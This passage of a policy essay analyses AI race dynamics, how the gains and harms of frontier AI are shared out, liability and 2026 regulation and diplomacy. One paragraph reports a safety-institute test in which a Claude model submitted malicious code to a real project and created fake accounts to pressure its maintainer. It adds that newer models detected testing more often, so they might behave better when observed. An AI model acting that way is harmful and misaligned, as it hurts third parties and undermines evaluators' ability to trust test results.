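When a country is certain that its rival will act, the size of the harm makes no difference to its own decision. But a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make the harm matter, and larger harms matter more. For a catastrophe as bad as extinction, the harm cancels out only if the country is nearly certain that the rival will act.

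Tan's own payoffs also allow for restraint. By definition, a country in the suicide region expects to lose by deploying. If either country knew that its rival would never deploy, it would do better to do nothing. The suicide region therefore looks much like the Trust world, in which fear of the other side drives the race.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses also keeps some chance of winning. If two states are equal and only one pauses, its rival has a 68 per cent chance of winning, so the risk of losing control falls from 15 to about 10 per cent, equivalent to a q of 0.68. If both pause, the risk disappears. The follower in Tan's model can't influence the risk this way, because the race ends once the leader deploys.

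Tan defends the assumption by pointing to timing. The RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan's countries are already in one and each expects the other to accelerate. The assumption is reasonable if the rival is weeks from deployment and nobody can stop it, but it is harder to defend if the two governments still have years to watch and influence each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to do so, because racing tends to convince the other side that it has no choice. If so, q depends partly on what the country does. They wrote in 2025 that China and the United States were not yet racing. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear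 determined to race, although the Trump administration talked of winning. Intentions can change quickly, so this supports a q below 1 now but is much weaker evidence about a future in which both countries are close to superintelligence.

### Restraint when countries can watch each other

Models in which the players can react to each other give more reason for hope than Tan's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

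If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, and in between either outcome is possible. When the risk is the same however far the leader has outrun safety research, the two cutoffs for the rate of disaster are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. With α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half of top speed, but only 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine tenths of top speed. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less progress by waiting for it.

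Shared harm deters firms in this model because the risk depends on the more advanced firm. A leader that slows down makes both firms safe until its rival catches up, and by then the rival may prefer to slow down as well. Secrecy weakens this deterrent because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

Distrust can also undo the restraint that shared danger creates. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and model two firms, each unsure whether the other is a fanatic that will never stop. When the risk is high, a firm that is not a fanatic wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the two firms suspect each other enough,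 they race until disaster strikes, even when neither is a fanatic.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could wait for a rival to respond. In its example, which uses assumed numbers, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower gradually loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader's pause therefore slows its rival somewhat, an effect that neither Tan's model nor Roussel and colleagues' includes.

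A pause by both countries becomes harder to sustain as they install more computing power, because a country that cheated could reach the frontier sooner. Two years into the pause, the trailing country could catch up in less than six months. Each side therefore needs better monitoring to deter the other from cheating, and in Gan's example the agreement is no longer worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

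Gan also finds that some national rules can backfire. A cap on the monthly risk that a country's companies may take makes them less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it can make a catastrophe more likely worldwide if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets the less careful follower catch up at a dangerous stage.

### Competition and uncounted harm

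A racing developer goes too fast because it wants the prize for finishing first and because it ignores the harm to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two causes in a model of three companies competing to move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to suit all three, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent.

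Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine tenths of the gap between those probabilities, even if each company still counts only its own share of the danger. But the contest's share of the gap depends on whether it is removed before or after the problem of uncounted harm to others, because each problem makes the other worse. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap and uncounted harm for 35 per cent. If racing carries only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent.

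These shares come from assumptions about companies, so we can't use them to predict how countries would behave. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would devote half their computing power to research on stronger models. The model does show why a government could count all the harm at home, and even all the harm abroad, and still go too fast. It also shows that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

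An experiment provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

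Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and often when they were behind. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the danger. However, Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of rivals' moves, and a game with 338 players is weak evidence of how governments would behave. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, and by Tan's reasoning a private risk should deter more than a shared one.

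### Why laboratories are different

Tan lists gain-of-function research among the activities to which the cancellation effect applies. Countries share the harm from a pandemic, but the risks from separate laboratories mostly add up, as in the earlier example of ten laboratories. A country that closes its own laboratory therefore removes all of that laboratory's risk, whatever other countries do.

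In Tan's AI model, the first deployment ends the race, so only the first system deployed poses a risk. If each country's system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and the rival is certain to deploy, holding back leaves the risk at 15 per cent. If later deployments were dangerous too, the risks would accumulate, much as they do with laboratories. Two systems would together carry a risk of about 28 per cent, and a country that held back would cut this to 15 per cent even if its rival went ahead. Roussel and colleagues concede that the loser of the race might still build its own system, a possibility their model leaves out.

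Scientists also race to publish first. If either Fouchier's or Kawaoka's group had held back, the other might have been more eager to finish, and hurry can make people careless. But each experiment was dangerous whether or not the other succeeded, so if Fouchier's group had never made its strain, there would have been one fewer dangerous virus that could escape.

A ban can also move some pathogen research to riskier laboratories abroad, which offsets part of the ban's benefit, much as a rival's deployment does in AI. The two cases differ more in how much the winner gains. In pathogen research, a country whose scientists come second can read the winner's paper and use much of what it contains, so the winner's advantage is small. During the H5N1 controversy, influenza researchers jointly stopped the disputed experiments, and a group that fell behind risked losing credit for a discovery. In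 AI, governments that fear losing their independence would find a joint pause much harder to accept.

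## Where the gains and harms of frontier AI fall

A country without a rival could still accept too much risk from AI, because the gains and the harms would go to different people. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so their profits, taxes and any military advantage go mainly to those two countries, while a loss of control could kill people everywhere. Under the earlier permit rule, a regulator that counts only its own citizens in effect multiplies the benefits by b/s, where b is the home share of the benefit and s is the home share of the harm. If the United States received half the benefit of frontier AI and suffered 4 per cent of the harm, its regulator would tolerate 12.5 times the risk that a regulator counting everyone in the world would.

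Suppose that an advanced system would be worth $10 trillion a year to the world forever, with half of the gain going to Americans. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the total gain is worth about $333 trillion today. Let q again be the probability of catastrophe, here a single chance that the system kills everyone. At $13 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $4,420 trillion. A regulator that counts only Americans would approve the system if q were below 3.8 per cent. A regulator that counts everyone in the world, and values each life equally, would approve it only if q were below 0.3 per cent. Both would reject it at 15 per cent, the risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing state.

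These calculations apply the value of a statistical life to risks far larger than the small ones from which economists derive it. They also leave out the effect of a rival.

### How much of the gain is American

Half is only a guess at b, and the evidence gives very different answers depending on what one measures.

| Measure of the gain | American share (b) | b/s if s is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
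| People who use AI, mid-2025 | about 7% | 1.8 |
| Use of Anthropic's Claude models, 2025 | 21.6% | 5.4 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | about 67% | 17 |

The number of users comes from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which estimates from Microsoft's data that 15 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI, and 26.3 per cent of Americans. The data on Claude's usage come from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The revenue figure comes from 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news brief. It reports that about a third of Anthropic's revenue came from outside the United States, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore comes from the United States, although Americans are a small share of the world's AI users.

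None of the three measures is the gain itself. People usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them, so a user in Lagos or Lyon keeps some of the benefit even when the payment goes to California. Let v be the part of the total gain that developers, their investors and their suppliers keep, let e be the American share of that part, and let u be the American share of what users gain. Then

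b = ve + (1 − v)u

If e is 0.9 and u is 0.22 (roughly the American share of Claude's use), companies would have to keep about 41 per cent of the whole gain for b to reach one half. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. At 2 per cent, b is about 0.23 and b/s is about 6.

AI developers could do better than past innovators because there are few of them and their products may replace expensive labour. So far their owners have mostly gained from the expectation of profit. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic earned its first operating profit, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Other American companies also take a share. Amazon and Google sold 47 per cent of Anthropic's output in 2025 through their cloud services and kept about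 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

The ratio of 12.5 has the same mixed-units problem that came up with pathogen research, because it measures gains in dollars and harm in deaths. If lives were also valued in proportion to income, the American share of the harm would be 26 per cent and b/s would be about 1.9. If every life instead counted equally, a dollar should arguably count for more when it goes to a poor person, which would pull b below one half. A ratio of 12.5 is hard to defend under either approach, although a ratio well above 1 seems likely.

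If every user gains equally and a loss of control kills the same fraction of people everywhere, b/s is a country's rate of AI use divided by the world average of 15 per cent. The ratio is 1.8 for the United States, 2.4 for Britain and 4.0 for the United Arab Emirates, where 59.4 per cent of working-age people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts use below 10 per cent in many poorer countries, so their ratio is below 1 and a selfish regulator there would be stricter than a world-minded one.

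The gap between rich and poor users may last. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) compares 101 countries and finds that Claude use correlates strongly (0.86) with how many of a country's jobs consist of tasks that AI agents could do, though Anthropic's own models rated those tasks. Poor countries have fewer such jobs. They could also lose income without using AI. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) argues that governments should watch how AI changes the foreign economies on which they depend. A country that runs call centers for American companies is an obvious example.

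### Gains at another country's expense

Military and political power doesn't fit the formula, because one country's gain is another's loss. Suppose AI is worth $1 trillion a year to the world and the United States receives 23 per cent of that. If the United States also gains power over other countries, which it values at $1 trillion, and those countries lose as much, the world's total benefit is still $1 trillion but the American gain is $1.23 trillion. In the permit rule, b is then 1.23 and b/s is about 31.

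So b can exceed 1 for AI, which would be strange for pathogen research. President Trump described AI similarly in September 2026, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A government that thinks this way could approve a system that makes the world worse off overall, even with no risk of an accident.

### Where each kind of harm lands

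Loss of control over AI is the harm most like a pandemic. If it killed everyone, each country's share of the deaths would equal its share of the world's population, and no country could escape as New Zealand escaped most of COVID-19. The harm from a smaller loss of control might be spread less evenly. If AI systems disrupted banks or power grids, they would probably do the most damage where companies relied most on AI, which would raise the American share.

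Misuse often harms people outside the developer's country. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. A year later, somebody attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Americans are frequent targets of cyberattacks too, so their share of this harm is probably above 4 per cent. A pathogen made with AI could cause a pandemic, which would harm people in the developer's country as well as abroad.

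When one state uses AI to dominate others, nearly all the harm falls abroad, unless its leaders also use it against their own citizens. A selfish regulator has almost no reason to prevent such domination and may see it as the purpose of the technology.

The three harms therefore give a selfish government reasons for different policies. It has some reason to make its own developers careful and a stronger one to keep powerful models away from its enemies. This matches American policy in November 2026, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. It did so in the week that President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The restrictions may slow a rival, but they don't make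 American systems easier to control.

Compensation could partly correct the neglect of misuse. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds the law on cross-border AI harm underdeveloped and looks for models, such as strict liability and shared compensation funds, in nuclear liability, vaccine injury schemes and environmental law. Such models work only if survivors can claim and the defendant can pay. Anthropic said in its filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Dina reports a hoped-for valuation of up to $2 trillion for the company, so its shareholders could lose at most about 1/2,200 of the cost of every American's death. Liability would therefore leave developers bearing almost none of the harm from loss of control.

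### What small incidents can teach

Regulators of pathogen research have a record of laboratory infections to debate, but AI's record is much shorter. If ten leading developers had each worked for three years without a catastrophic loss of control, the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories would put the highest plausible risk at 3/30, or 10 per cent per developer per year. Even that loose limit would apply only to the systems of those years, and developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months.

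In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The incident was a little like a laboratory escape, in that people briefly let out a danger they were studying in order to reduce.

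The institute then replayed the scenario, which a biosafety officer cannot do with a laboratory accident, and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Being able to repeat accidents easily should let regulators learn faster about AI than about laboratories. But newer Claude models, which attacked less often, also stated more often that they were being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, whereas a virus spreads the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A falling rate of incidents in tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a falling rate of laboratory infections.

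### Disputed probabilities

Step 2 of the original argument, that a regulator gives full weight to harm at home, is even harder to check for AI than for pathogens, because a government that dismisses the probability of harm will act just like one that does not care. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. A regulator that accepted that figure for the system in the first example would reject the system even if it counted only the harm to Americans. President Trump said in September that people who warn about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, q is close to zero and there is little harm to count, at home or abroad.

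Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, accept that scientists do not agree on the probability of extinction, and say that most experts who warn of it do not claim it is likely. People can therefore disagree honestly about the risk. As with the ferret experiments, how hard a government tries to find out the risk is a better test of its concern.

By this test Britain does fairly well. Its latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protection for public services. Its AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

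### American permits in practice

The United States does not formally require a permit for frontier AI, but in 2026 it began to act as though it did. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, while disclaiming any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats these measures as licensing in practice.

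A government that cared only about its companies' profits would not have done this, so the episode is evidence that officials will give up some benefit to reduce a danger. It is less clear which danger they had in mind. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, which suggests officials were more worried about misuse than loss of control. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials estimate the chance of losing control at all.

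President Trump softened his tone that month. Asked on CBS whether the country should accept AI's risks in order to stay ahead of China, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). In the terms of the permit rule, he would give something up to reduce harm at home if the country kept its gain in power. China has required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023, although Trump said it had no such restrictions. Its rules deal mostly with what content the services may produce.

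Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed much stricter rules in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

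Anthropic receives much of the gain, but it would lose much less under the rule it is asking for than by stopping alone, because every other American developer would have to wait too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping the rules to suit itself. A large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small one can. That is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it doesn't affect whether the risk is real. Amodei's rules would protect foreigners as much as Americans, since a safer model is safer for everyone.

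### The talks between Trump and Xi

If the United States and China received equal gains from AI, the shares would predict that China would be the more cautious of the two. With half the benefit each, b/s would be 12.5 for the United States but only about 3 for China, which has four times as many people to lose. China also gives away more of its benefit. Its developers release many models that anyone can download, which Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes as a way to court the rest of the world. (Nobody can withdraw such a model if people misuse it, so the same policy adds to the harm abroad.)

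The two leaders' statements in September fit the prediction. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and the September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). But a country that is behind in a race has its own reason to ask the country ahead to slow down. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks referred to jointly preventing "misuse and abuse", which would place little burden on Chinese developers.

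The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

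Two selfish governments could easily make an agreement like this, because an AI system that started a war by mistake would do enormous harm to both of them and little elsewhere. Their combined share of the deaths might be close to 100 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for a loss of control that killed everyone. An agreement on military decisions would therefore be weak evidence of whether they would agree to slow down for the sake of the 79 per cent of people who live in other countries.

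### Countries with less of the industry

If shares of the gain drive policy, countries with few frontier developers should want stricter international rules, since other countries would bear most of the cost. Britain under Burnham fits well. It has 0.8 per cent of the world's people and a small part of the industry, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

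- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had already pitched Britain as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He is putting the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense because a British law would reach few of the developers that endanger Britain. It also spares British industry from a new law for now, which a government that counted only British gains would prefer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan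 needs the United States and China, the two countries with the most to give up.

The European Union also partly fits, since it has few frontier developers and the best-known binding AI law. Druzin and colleagues object that the law does not directly confront extinction, but the code of practice that followed in July 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. During negotiations over the law in late 2023, France and Germany, which each had a promising developer, argued against binding rules for such models, as one would expect of governments that hoped for a larger b.

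Other cases go against the prediction. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China and dozens of other countries supported. British officials said that it did not adequately address national security or global governance, so the refusal may not show a preference for weaker rules. But Britain's share of the industry hardly changed between that refusal and Burnham's campaign, so a new prime minister and more capable models probably explain the shift better.

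Poorer countries are harder for the theory to explain. They use AI least, so by the user-based measure they should be the strictest. Yet 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). They may care more about getting a larger share of the benefit than about a risk they can do little to reduce. The United Arab Emirates has likewise sought American chips and data centres, although it develops few frontier models. Its government may be responding to the high benefit its users already receive, or hoping to join the industry.

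### A legal duty to regulate

International law might require states to take into account harm that they have no self-interested reason to consider. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, basing the argument on two parts of international law.

1. Under the precautionary principle, states should not put off preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm just because scientists are uncertain about it. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law.
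2. The right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.
3. AI may threaten everyone's life, and nobody has shown that the probability is zero, so states must regulate its development.

If a state had a duty to protect its own people, its government could no longer ignore possible deaths at home because they are uncertain, which would correct the error in step 2. A duty to people abroad would correct a separate error by making the government count foreign harm as well.

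The duty to people abroad is more contestable. The United States has long read its main human rights treaty as covering only people within its territory. Environmental law offers firmer support, since the International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that every state must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate. But scientists can't yet measure the effect of a training run as they can that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Even if states accepted the principle, they could not use it to decide whether to refuse a system at a risk of 0.3 per cent or 3.8 per cent.

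Enforcement would be easier in domestic courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, relying partly on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court rejected the government's argument that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the world's to matter. Somebody could bring a similar case over AI in a European country that hosts a frontier developer, but the United States and China host most frontier developers, and neither has joined the convention.
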